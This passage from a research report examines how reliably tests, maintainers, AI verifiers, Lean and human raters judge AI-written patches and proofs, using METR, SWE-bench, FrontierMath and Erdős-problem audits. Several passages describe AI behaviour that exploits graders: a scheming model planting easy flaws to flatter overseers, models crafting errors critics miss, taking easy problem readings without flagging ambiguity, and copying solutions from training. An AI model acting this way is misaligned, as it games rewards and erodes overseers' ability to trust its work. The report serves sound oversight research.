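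The labels are also uncertain, because an AI model decided which natural answers were wrong. When Venkat and Anjali rebuilt the labeller and reran it, 114 of the answers first marked wrong were marked right. But that much mislabelling would not explain the difference. If those 114 answers were right and the system withheld them as often as other right answers, it would still have withheld only about 47% of the remaining wrong answers.

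The system also withheld many correct answers. Among its natural answers, it withheld 35.7% of the correct ones and 43.7% of the wrong ones, a difference of only 8 points. Planting an error raised the rate by 37 to 48 points, depending on the kind of error. The contrast between planted and natural errors is therefore even larger after accounting for the answers the system would have withheld anyway.

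With these numbers, the seeding estimate comes to little more than half the actual number of wrong answers. The system withheld about 179 of the 410 natural wrong answers, and its average catch rate for the four judged kinds of planted error was 77.5%, so the formula gives 179/0.775, or about 231. Venkat and Anjali conclude that the catch rate for planted errors overstates how well a system detects real ones, and that studies should report both rates.

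Planted errors will not always be easier to catch, because their designers choose how hard to make them. Litvak made the errors subtler after the first attempt, while Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models could already solve. Neither study can show whether its flaws are harder or easier to find than those in ordinary papers. Litvak also notes that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. Natural errors that someone later confirms, such as bugs in real software patches, avoid this problem but take longer to collect.

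### Who can plant a flaw

Whoever plants a flaw must understand the work well enough to know that the original was sound and that the change breaks it. The graders don't need that understanding.

This requirement affects which errors a study includes. Dong and colleagues excluded any planted score that experts could not check from the video itself. One of their biology videos contained an unplanted error of this excluded kind. It placed DNA copying in the first phase of meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, but the copying happens before meiosis begins. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one said they did not know enough to judge it. EduPanel's AI judge noticed the mistake. The 44% catch rate therefore leaves out the errors that overseers are most likely to miss because of a capability gap.

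Planted flaws can be somewhat harder than those people could find unaided, because confirming a flaw is easier once someone has pointed it out. An AI model can propose flaws for specialists to check, as in Tampered ML. But those specialists rejected or doubted a third of the flaws in the hardest group, even though they could at least follow the experiments.

An investigator can reverse a sign in a proof or delete a line of code even if nobody present understands the work. In that case, the investigator would not know whether the change mattered or whether the original was right. Graders who caught such changes would show that they read carefully, but they might still miss a mistake in the central idea.

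A more capable model could plant deeper flaws and confirm that they are real, but the investigator would have to trust it. A scheming model could choose flaws that are easy to find, to make its overseers look more reliable than they are. Planted flaws can therefore measure graders only on work that some trusted person or system understands, which is also the limit of sandwiching. For harder work, investigators have to extrapolate from easier work, where graders probably catch more flaws.

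## Software patches judged by tests, maintainers and auditors

Software projects are a good place to check a grader's verdicts because their maintainers already judge other people's code. The usual grader for AI-written code is a suite of tests, each of which runs part of the program and checks the result.

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, grades patches (proposed changes to the code) by running tests. Its 500 tasks come from problem reports, or issues, that developers of 12 open-source Python projects have since resolved. The model is given the issue and the old code but not the tests. A patch must pass both the tests that fail on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed, and the tests that already pass and would fail only if the patch broke something else.

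Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, explain that the tests come from the original fix, and that developers wrote most of them to confirm that this fix works, not to accept every working fix. The suite can therefore pass a bad patch because it tests too few inputs, or fail a good one because it checks a detail that isn't in the issue.

### Passing patches that maintainers would reject

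In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, published a study of false acceptance by these tests. METR recruited four maintainers, the developers who decide which patches to merge into a project's main code, from three of the 12 projects. They covered 95 of the 500 issues. The patches came from five models that are now old, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches, of which 265 had passed the tests. For each patch, they decided whether to merge it or request changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being ready. METR didn't tell them who had written each patch. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed a grader built from tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect from a contributor.

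METR found that, on average, a model's patch passed the tests on about 56% of issues, but the maintainers would have merged it on only about 21%, a gap of 35 points.

Part of that gap could come from maintainers who are strict or inconsistent. To measure this, METR mixed in 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of them. METR divided the merge rate for AI patches by 0.68, which raised it from 21% to about 31%. The adjusted gap is about 24 points, and roughly half of the passing patches would still not be merged.

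This is the share of accepted patches that are wrong, not the false acceptance rate. We can estimate that rate if, as METR assumed, no patch that failed the tests deserved merging. Out of 100 attempts, about 25 unmergeable patches then pass the tests and 44 fail, so the false acceptance rate is about 36%. "Wrong" here means unfit to merge, which is much broader than failing to fix the issue.

The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject 32% of good patches and never accept a bad one. If they also accepted 10% of bad patches, the correction given earlier would put the share of passing patches that are fit to merge at about 47% instead of 55%. The baseline is also uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 80%, and METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. Over that range, the share of passing patches that are unfit to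 merge goes from about 32% to 53%. Some maintainers may also have recognised the human-written patches, which were already part of their projects. That would have raised the baseline and made the AI patches look worse.

The tests' pass rate rose faster than the merge rate, by 9.6 points a year after adjustment. This is weak evidence that the tests become more lenient as models improve. The difference is significant at the 10% level but not at 5%, and among models that were the best available when released, it shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1.

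### Wrong code, poor style and no second attempt

A maintainer could reject a patch because it didn't properly fix the issue, broke other code, was badly written, or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two reasons mean that the tests passed code that doesn't work. The Decoder, a news site, reported that many of the rejections were for basic functional errors, not just style.

The mix differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed review more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its patches that passed the tests also failed to do what the issue asked. With Claude Opus 4, the main change was that many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind Anthropic's models.

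The maintainers' estimates of progress help separate small faults from large ones. If a patch counts as good when they judged it more than 80% of the way to being ready, the unadjusted gap falls from 35 points to 24, so about a third of the gap came from patches they thought nearly ready. Many human-written patches also fell just short of approval, since about 85% met this looser standard but only 68% were approved.

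The models also had just one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR therefore doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable patches, and thinks that better instructions could solve many of the problems. This caveat applies to the models' abilities, not to the tests, which passed the patches as submitted. In training, those patches would have received full reward.

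*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) looked for wrong code without considering style, using a language model to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified. Some of these ran code that the original tests never reached. Others were designed to catch deliberately broken patches that had passed every earlier test. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches (19.8%) that had passed the original ones, and the leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. In one task, the program must give a password to a database tool that accepts only text. Twenty-five patches didn't convert non-text passwords to text, but passed because the original tests used only text passwords.

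Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and classified 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. But their first set of new tests was itself too strict on 53 of the 500 tasks, where it checked for details specific to the original fix, and they had to correct those tests.

Comparing a patch directly with the original fix has the same weakness. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial AI auditor overturned 26.8% of passing patches by writing tests that the original fix passed and the model's patch failed. But a patch can differ from the original fix without being wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews PatchDiff, an earlier audit of 877 passing patches. Running all of the developers' tests, not just the benchmark's selection, showed that 68 were wrong. Automatically generated comparisons found suspicious differences in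 260. People inspected 77 of the suspicious patches and judged 22 wrong and four right, but could not decide about the other 51.

The software that reads the test results can also cause wrong verdicts. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which fixing only that software changed the verdicts on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified.

### Tests that fail correct patches

A failing test result is harder to audit than a passing one. An auditor can prove that a pass was wrong by finding one input that crashes the patch, but checking a failure means deciding whether the issue required what the test checked.

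OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and keeping 500 that seemed fair. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) describes a second review, covering the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked any problem they reported.

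They found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix. One task is to make a diagram tool show the types that programmers declare in their code. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a patch that solves the problem under any other name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that was not in the task description. For example, a mathematics library's developers had fixed three issues in one patch, and the benchmark described one of them but tested all three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

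The 59.4% figure applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose from those a strong model often failed. Faulty tests make a task hard to pass, so this sample contains far more of them than a random one would. The figure corresponds to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500 if all the unaudited tasks are sound.

METR's study seems to contradict the audit. Its maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and METR found only one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. But METR did not choose these patches at random, and the maintainers were judging whether to merge them, so they could reject a working patch for being badly written and thus agree with tests that had wrongly failed it. With only 27 issues, the result is also compatible with the tests rejecting valid patches on as many as 18% of issues.

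In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks. It withdrew this advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for every task and flagged 286 tasks as apparently faulty. Two groups then reviewed those 286 separately.

In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times and a researcher made the final decision. The agents could run the tests and read the rest of the project's code, which may make a requirement obvious even when the instructions omit it. In the other review, five engineers assessed each task, forming their own views from the instructions, the tests and the original fix before seeing the filter's analysis. The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4%), and the engineers 249 (34.1%). OpenAI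 estimates that about 30% are broken. Neither group looked at the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so the estimate leaves out any broken tasks among them.

"Broken" also covers tests that are too weak. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. This leaves roughly a quarter of the tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions, any of which can cause correct work to fail. An independent audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable.

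Yet the best models were passing 80.3% of the public tasks, so fewer than a quarter could have been impossible. A model can sometimes guess the missing detail or remember it from training. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, some models had also copied solutions from the projects' histories. A broken task is therefore one whose verdict is unreliable, but models can sometimes still pass it.

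Aggarwal and Hu estimated how common overly strict tests are in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. They gave two AI judges the instructions and tests for every task and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. A task counted as too strict only if both judges answered no. On tasks that people had already audited or that nearly all leading systems solved, the judges flagged 89% of the strict tasks and 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of all tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% in SWE-bench Pro. The judges may be less accurate on borderline tasks, since they were checked only on clear cases. SWE-bench Pro also had no known sound tasks to check them on.

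To check the flags, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen only the test requirements that the instructions left open. Of 2,186 patches that had failed on the flagged tasks, 61% now passed. Some of these were probably wrong, because loosening any test lets more patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of these patches that were correct.

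### How a faulty key distorts a grader's error rate

Researchers often use test results as the answer key when they evaluate other graders, such as human or AI code reviewers. If the tests fail correct patches, reviewers who approve those patches look too lenient. This effect grows as the model writing the patches improves.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 tasks, and on 100 of them the tests fail every correct patch. On the other 900, the tests grade every patch correctly. The reviewer's true acceptance rate is 20% for wrong patches and 95% for correct ones, and the model solves the same share of tasks in both groups.

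| Patches that are truly right | Patches that pass the tests | Patches the key marks wrong | Right patches among those | Reviewer's measured false acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 550 | 50 | 27% |
| 80% | 72% | 280 | 80 | 41% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 145 | 95 | 69% |
| 100% | 90% | 100 | 100 | 95% |

When the model is right 80% of the time, 200 of its 1,000 patches are wrong, and the reviewer accepts 40 of them. The key also marks 80 right patches as wrong, and the reviewer accepts 76 of those. The measured rate of accepting wrong patches is therefore 116 out of 280, or 41%, although the true rate is 40 out of 200, or 20%.

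As the model improves, it produces fewer wrong patches but more correct ones that the key marks wrong. It can never pass more than 90% of the tasks. At that ceiling, every patch that the key marks wrong is correct, so the "false acceptance rate" is the rate at which the reviewer accepts correct patches. Someone who tested the reviewer on successively better models would see the rate rise from 27% to 69% and might conclude that the models were becoming too good for the reviewer to judge, even though the reviewer was as good as before.

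In real benchmarks, faults are also concentrated in the tasks that systems fail. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged 5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that at least 90% of the 30 leading systems solved, and 85% of those that none of them solved. The best reported score at the time of OpenAI's February audit was 80.9%, or about 95 failures. If these included all 82 faulty tasks, up to 86% of the patches marked wrong could have been right. The true share was probably lower, because models do pass some faulty tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model had seen the fixes in training.

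Weak tests also distort the false-rejection rate. If a reviewer rejects a patch for a real bug that the tests miss, the answer key counts the rejection as false. METR's maintainers would have looked far too strict if METR had graded them against the tests.

Both distortions appear in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), in which Shen, Zhang and Wang had Claude Opus 5.5 review 90 patches that had all passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The answer key came from stronger tests by Yu and colleagues, which marked 60 patches wrong and 30 right. After collecting the reviews, Shen and colleagues rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11. Eight patches went from wrong to right, seven of them because the failing test checked a detail of the original fix that the issue didn't specify. Three went from right to wrong because they mishandled an input that no test covered.

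| Opus 5.5 at high effort | Original key | Corrected key |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patches accepted | 33 of 60 (55%) | 25 of 55 (45%) |
| Right patches rejected | 5 of 30 (17%) | 2 of 35 (6%) |

All 11 corrections agreed with the reviewer's verdicts, reducing its errors from 38 to 27. The reviewer may have been right each time, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that correcting labels after the verdicts are known can bias the labels in its favour. They rechecked all 90 labels partly for this reason. If they had rechecked only the patches where the reviewer and the key disagreed, any correction would have favoured the reviewer.

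The corrected answer key may still be too strict. An AI model judged that for 32 of the 55 patches still marked wrong, the issue may not require what the failing test checks. It judged that the issue clearly requires it for only six. The reviewer's actual false acceptance rate could therefore be well below 45%, but no person has confirmed these judgements.

Faulty tests can also limit how far the share of divergent episodes falls. In the earlier formula, the share falls as *a*, the pass rate of honest work, rises. If the tests fail every honest solution on 16% of tasks, *a* can never exceed 0.84. With 20 wrong outputs and a 5% chance of acceptance for each, the divergent share would then stay at about 10% however capable the model became, compared with the 1.3% calculated for *a* = 0.98. The share could be lower if strict tests also accept fewer wrong outputs. The audits covered public benchmarks,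 and the tests that developers use in training may have more faults or fewer.

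## Mathematical proofs checked by specialists and proof software

Few people can check research-level proofs, and AI models now help write many of them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports in *AI in math* that 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 included an acknowledgement of AI use, up from 4% in April.

Specialists are the obvious reference standard, though few proofs will get as much of their attention as one did in May 2026. That month OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a paper the same day that verified the argument and rewrote it for human readers.

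Confidence in a proof can also change as more people read it. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems set by specialists for a challenge called First Proof. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that, after expert feedback, the company considered at least five attempts likely to be correct. OpenAI had been confident in another attempt, but experts had by then judged it wrong. They were still reviewing several others.

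### What proof software guarantees

Mathematicians can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, where the theorem and every step of the argument are computer code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms and the steps before it. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone can follow it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the formal statement is true, unless the kernel has a bug or the code contains a hidden extra assumption.

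But the kernel can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. If a formal version allowed zero, 0³ + 1³ = 1³ would refute it, and the kernel would accept the refutation.

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) list wrong specifications among the limits of formal checking in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Human Comprehension*. They also argue that if an AI writes formal proofs too long for people to inspect, we again have to trust the AI. That seems too pessimistic, because the kernel checks long proofs as strictly as short ones. People have to read only the statement and the definitions it relies on, which may be a small part of the whole. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) describes an OpenAI release from August 2026 that ran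 to 249 pages but contained only ten results, each with a formal proof.

Lean is a much better reference standard for right results than for wrong ones. An accepted formal proof shows that a result is right, so investigators can count how often a grader rejects such results. A result without a formal proof may still be right, because perhaps nobody has managed to write one yet. To count false acceptances, investigators need results they know to be wrong, which requires a counterexample, a formal proof of the opposite, or a specialist who can point to the broken step.

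A formal proof may also fail to match the paper it accompanies. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. It published a written proof together with Lean code that it described as a formalisation of the paper's results. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the code often placed stronger conditions on the derivatives of various functions than the paper did. The Lean check therefore doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct.

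Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the comparison, thinks the code contains a solution, but not the one in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If so, the theorem is true, but the written argument, which no software has checked, could still contain an error. If it does, a referee who approved it would be wrong, but a study that used Lean as its answer key would count the approval as correct.

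### An AI verifier and 700 open problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects problems posed by Erdős. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind gave Aletheia, a research agent built on the Gemini model, the 700 problems then marked as open. The team had too few specialists to read 700 answers, so it narrowed them down with the agent's own verifier, which reads proofs written in ordinary language. The verifier passed 212 as potentially correct (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*).

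Mathematicians then graded those 212. Most of the first group were not experts in the relevant field and worked quickly, which made their grading somewhat less accurate. They passed 27 candidates on to specialists, who examined each carefully and consulted outside experts when they were unsure whether a correct solution was new. Twelve answers were too ambiguous to grade, in some cases because the question was open-ended.

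| Verdict on the other 200 answers | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct, but missed the intended problem | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

68.5% of the gradable solutions that the verifier accepted were wrong. If a correct answer to an unintended question also counts as wrong, the share is 93.5%.

The false acceptance rate is the share of all wrong solutions that the verifier passed, and neither figure measures it. We can't calculate it because Feng and colleagues did not have people grade the solutions to the other 488 problems. We can put rough limits on it if we assume that each of those problems produced one solution, which the verifier rejected. If all 488 were wrong, the verifier passed 137 of 625 wrong solutions, or 22%. If the verifier was better than chance, the rejected solutions were right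 less often than the accepted ones, of which 31.5% were technically correct. At least 334 of the 488 were then wrong, so the false acceptance rate was at most 29%.

The invented grader in the first section had a similar rate, 30%, yet at most 24% of what it accepted was wrong. This verifier accepted mostly wrong work because the model was right on only somewhere between 9% and 31.5% of the problems.

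These limits depend on the human grading. If the first group hastily rejected some correct solutions, the true number of flawed ones is below 137. The agent may also have written several drafts for a problem before its verifier passed one, in which case the rate per draft is lower. For training, though, the chance that the verifier passes at least one flawed draft matters more.

Many of the 50 misdirected answers arose because the researchers had not told Aletheia which definitions Bloom's site uses, so it used a different but legitimate meaning of a technical term. Other problems were misworded in ways that made them too easy. For problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a nontrivial question that the site had copied accurately from one of Erdős's papers, but outside experts then pointed out that Erdős had misstated it there.

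Proof software would not have caught this. If someone had formalized the same readings and their proofs in Lean, the kernel would have accepted all 63 technically correct solutions, including the 50 (79%) that missed the intended problem. In training, a model that noticed an easy reading of a hard problem would get full reward for using it without mentioning the ambiguity, while an honest attempt at the intended problem would probably fail. Formal grading can therefore leave divergent episodes even if the kernel never makes a mistake.

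Feng and colleagues spent the most effort checking whether solutions were already in the literature and whether they addressed the intended problem. Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were already in the literature. These checks reduced the number of apparently new solutions from nine to five, although the mathematics had held up.

### The 722 manuscripts

On the advice of the mathematician Terence Tao, Feng and colleagues published their failures alongside their successes. OpenAI's largest release of mathematics has no comparable count of failures. On 6 October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems.

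About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that some of the rest could contain errors and promised to record corrections as new versions. It had been more definite in August about the smaller release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Its staff helped to formalise those proofs, and the company took responsibility for their correctness.

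OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the October release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. Techno-Science reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

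By late November, mathematicians had found errors that invalidated the conclusions of some of the corrected papers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. More than half of the results have no Lean proof, and these concerned him most.

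The three withdrawals and 14 revisions affect 2.4% of the manuscripts. This figure depends on how many manuscripts anyone has read closely, so it isn't an error rate. If specialists had carefully checked only 50 when those 17 changes were made, 34% of those checked would have needed changes. A random sample would give a better estimate of the error rate. If specialists checked 50 randomly chosen results without Lean proofs and found five wrong, they could estimate that 10% of such results are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval from about 4% to 21%.

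Getting specialists to read the papers may be difficult. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University told reporters that some were "AI garbage" that he would probably have deleted if a stranger had emailed them to him. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder about the papers he looked at, and noticed that they cited other researchers better.

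Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. A list of them would show how often the model succeeds.

Even a well-qualified panel may need a long time to check a single proof. In late October, OpenAI claimed to have proved part of another million-dollar problem, on the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Hindustan Times reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it.

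### Errors in the experts' answer keys

Most mathematics benchmarks ask for a final answer, such as a number, and compare it with a key so that no one has to read a proof. FrontierMath, run by Epoch AI, works this way. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems. A typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and some in the hardest group, Tier 4, take days.

The experts made many mistakes. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and began a thorough human review. A month later it released a second version that, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350 problems, it had corrected 135 and removed 12. Tier 4 had a similar error rate to the rest,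 with 19 of its 50 problems corrected or removed.

The 42% figure doesn't measure the share of wrong answers in the key, because some corrections may have changed a problem's wording but not its answer. The review could also have missed errors, particularly where a model and the problem's author made the same tempting mistake. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch AI's announcements, reports that models' scores rose after the corrections, while their ranking stayed broadly the same.

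If fatal errors in a third of the problems had each caused the answer key to mark the right answer as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67%. Anyone who used the key to assess another grader would also have blamed that grader for accepting correct answers, as happens with faulty software tests.

Yet a wrong key of this kind probably creates few divergent episodes. A model benefits only if it submits the same wrong answer as the key, and there are usually too many possible answers to guess. To match the key reliably, the model would have to predict the author's mistake, for instance by noticing an obvious shortcut that overlooks a special case. A faulty numerical key is therefore more likely to fail honest work than to reward dishonest work, whereas a reader can be talked into accepting a bad proof.

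### Letting an answer stand until someone refutes it

Marro and colleagues propose critique-resilient benchmarking for problems where nobody has an answer key or can check a whole solution. An answer counts as correct unless someone convincingly shows that it is wrong. People judge only specific objections, such as a claim that a counterexample contradicts a particular step.

One model writes a question along with its own answer, and a second model can challenge either. If a challenge succeeds, the question is dropped. Otherwise the second model gives its own answer, and the model that wrote the question must accept it or make a specific objection with evidence. The objection can be that missing steps make the answer impossible to check, so an unreadable proof can lose even if nobody finds a false statement in it. The two models may debate the objection for up to five turns each. The remaining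 models then vote on it, and if they are not unanimous, a person with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decides.

Marro and colleagues tried the method with eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in 44 areas of mathematics. The question survived challenges in 1,897 of 2,464 pairings of a question with an answering model. The models answered in 1,819 of these cases, and the question-writers accepted 1,201 of the answers without objection. People had to rule on only 61 claims in the main experiment, including some about the questions themselves.

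The resulting ranking of models correlated well with their scores in three mathematics competitions, at 0.82 to 0.85. That is a fairly easy test, because the eight models differed so much. In one competition, GPT-3.5 scored about 6% and the best model about 96%, so even a crude method should rank the models roughly correctly.

Each of the eight models also matched the human verdict on 87% to 93% of the 61 claims. Even GPT-3.5, which could solve few of the problems, was in this range. This supports the idea that a weak overseer can judge a specific objection to a strong model's work, at least once another model has found the objection and argued for it.

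If no critic finds the flaw in a wrong answer, the method accepts it. Marro and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that such an answer has survived scrutiny. The method's false acceptance rate therefore depends mainly on how many flaws the critics miss, which the experiment did not measure. Suppose critics find the flaw in 60 of 100 wrong answers, and the judges uphold 90% of those objections. The method would reject 54 of the wrong answers and accept 46, and it would still accept 40 if the judges were perfect.

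The critics' ability probably affected the results. GPT-4o won none of its contests on questions by GPT-5.2, but seven of eight on questions by GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 must have asked easier questions, but it may also have overlooked more errors in the answers, and the win rates alone don't separate these effects. The 1,201 unchallenged answers were accepted without any person looking at them.

A developer who used this method as a training reward would reward answers whose flaws the critics can't find. Marro and colleagues warn that models might learn to construct errors that escape such limited checks, which would give false assurance about the models' abilities. Stronger critics would help, but a critic trained in much the same way as the answering model may miss the same errors.

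Researchers could estimate how many flaws critics miss by giving them answers with known errors. The 137 flawed Erdős solutions would be good material if specialists marked where each one goes wrong, because their errors arose naturally in a model's work and they have already passed one AI verifier. They would still include only errors that people found.

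## Disagreement between raters when no answer is known

All the methods so far require knowing the right verdict on at least some outputs. When no right verdict is known, investigators can still give the same output to several raters and measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters give the same verdict.

### What one agreement figure implies

Suppose every output is either right or wrong, and two raters agree on 71% of them. On the other 29%, one rater passes the output and the other fails it, so exactly one of them is wrong. Together they make at least 29 errors per 100 outputs, so their average error rate is at least 14.5%.

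It could be much higher, because both may be wrong on some of the outputs where they agree. If *A* is the agreement rate and *B* is the share of outputs that both get wrong, then:

average error rate = (1 − *A*)/2 + *B*

*B* can be anything from zero to *A*, so agreement of 71% is compatible with an average error rate anywhere from 14.5% to 85.5%.

Getting a single number requires an assumption about *B*. The usual one is that the raters' errors are independent and equally frequent. If each has an error rate of *e*, both are right on (1 − *e*)² of outputs and both are wrong on *e*². Setting the sum of these equal to *A* and solving for *e* gives:

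*e* = (1 − √(2*A* − 1))/2

For 71% agreement, the raters' error rate is 17.6%. The equation has a second solution, 82.4%, which we can rule out only by assuming that the raters do better than chance.

Real raters often make the same mistakes. The correlation between their errors, *r*, is zero if the errors are independent and 1 if the raters always err together. For raters with equal error rates, the formula becomes:

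*e* = (1 − √(1 − 2(1 − *A*)/(1 − *r*)))/2

| Correlation between errors | Error rate at 71% agreement | Outputs that both get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6% | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 23.8% | 9.3% |
| 0.3 | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| 0.4 | 40.9% | 26.4% |

A modest correlation can more than double the estimate, and the agreement figure contains no information about the correlation.

Agreement rates also don't separate false acceptances from false rejections, because when one rater passes an output and the other fails it, either rater could be the one who is wrong. And raters can agree often without judging the work at all. Two raters who each pass 90% of outputs at random agree on 82% of them.

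Researchers often report Cohen's kappa to correct for agreement due to chance. Kappa is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by one minus the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. It does not correct for agreement due to shared mistakes.

### Estimating error rates from the pattern of votes

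A third rater adds information. Suppose raters 1 and 2 agree on 82% of outputs, and each agrees with rater 3 on 74%. If errors are independent, and equally common on right and wrong outputs, each pair's agreement satisfies:

2*A* − 1 = (1 − 2*e*₁)(1 − 2*e*₂)

where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the error rates of the two raters in the pair. The only better-than-chance rates that fit all three pairs are 10% for raters 1 and 2, and 20% for rater 3.

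In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a more general method. It allows error rates to differ between right and wrong outputs, so it can estimate each rater's false acceptance and false rejection rates separately. It assumes that every output has a true label that nobody sees, and that a rater's chance of giving each verdict depends only on that label. The calculation has four steps:

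1. Guess the true labels, for example by taking the majority verdict on each output.
2. Use these labels to estimate what share of outputs is right and how often each rater makes each kind of error.
3. Use those estimates to work out the probability that each output is right, given its votes.
4. Estimate the error rates again, counting each output as partly right and partly wrong according to its probability. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers settle.

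For instance, suppose the current estimates are that 70% of outputs are right and that all three raters pass 90% of right outputs. Raters 1 and 2 pass 30% of wrong outputs, and rater 3 passes only 10%. Raters 1 and 2 pass an output that rater 3 fails. The chance that an output is right and gets these votes is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.0567. The chance that it is wrong and gets them is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.0243. The probability that this output is right is therefore 0.0567/(0.0567 + 0.0243), or 70%. In the next step it counts as 0.7 of a right output and 0.3 of a wrong one, whereas under a majority vote it would count as entirely right.

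*Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used this method to combine the labels of two AI classifiers, starting from 400 human labels instead of a majority vote. Two raters' votes can't determine their error rates, even if their errors are independent, because there are more unknown rates than independent vote frequencies. Three raters giving pass-or-fail verdicts are just enough, because there are seven unknowns and seven independent vote frequencies.

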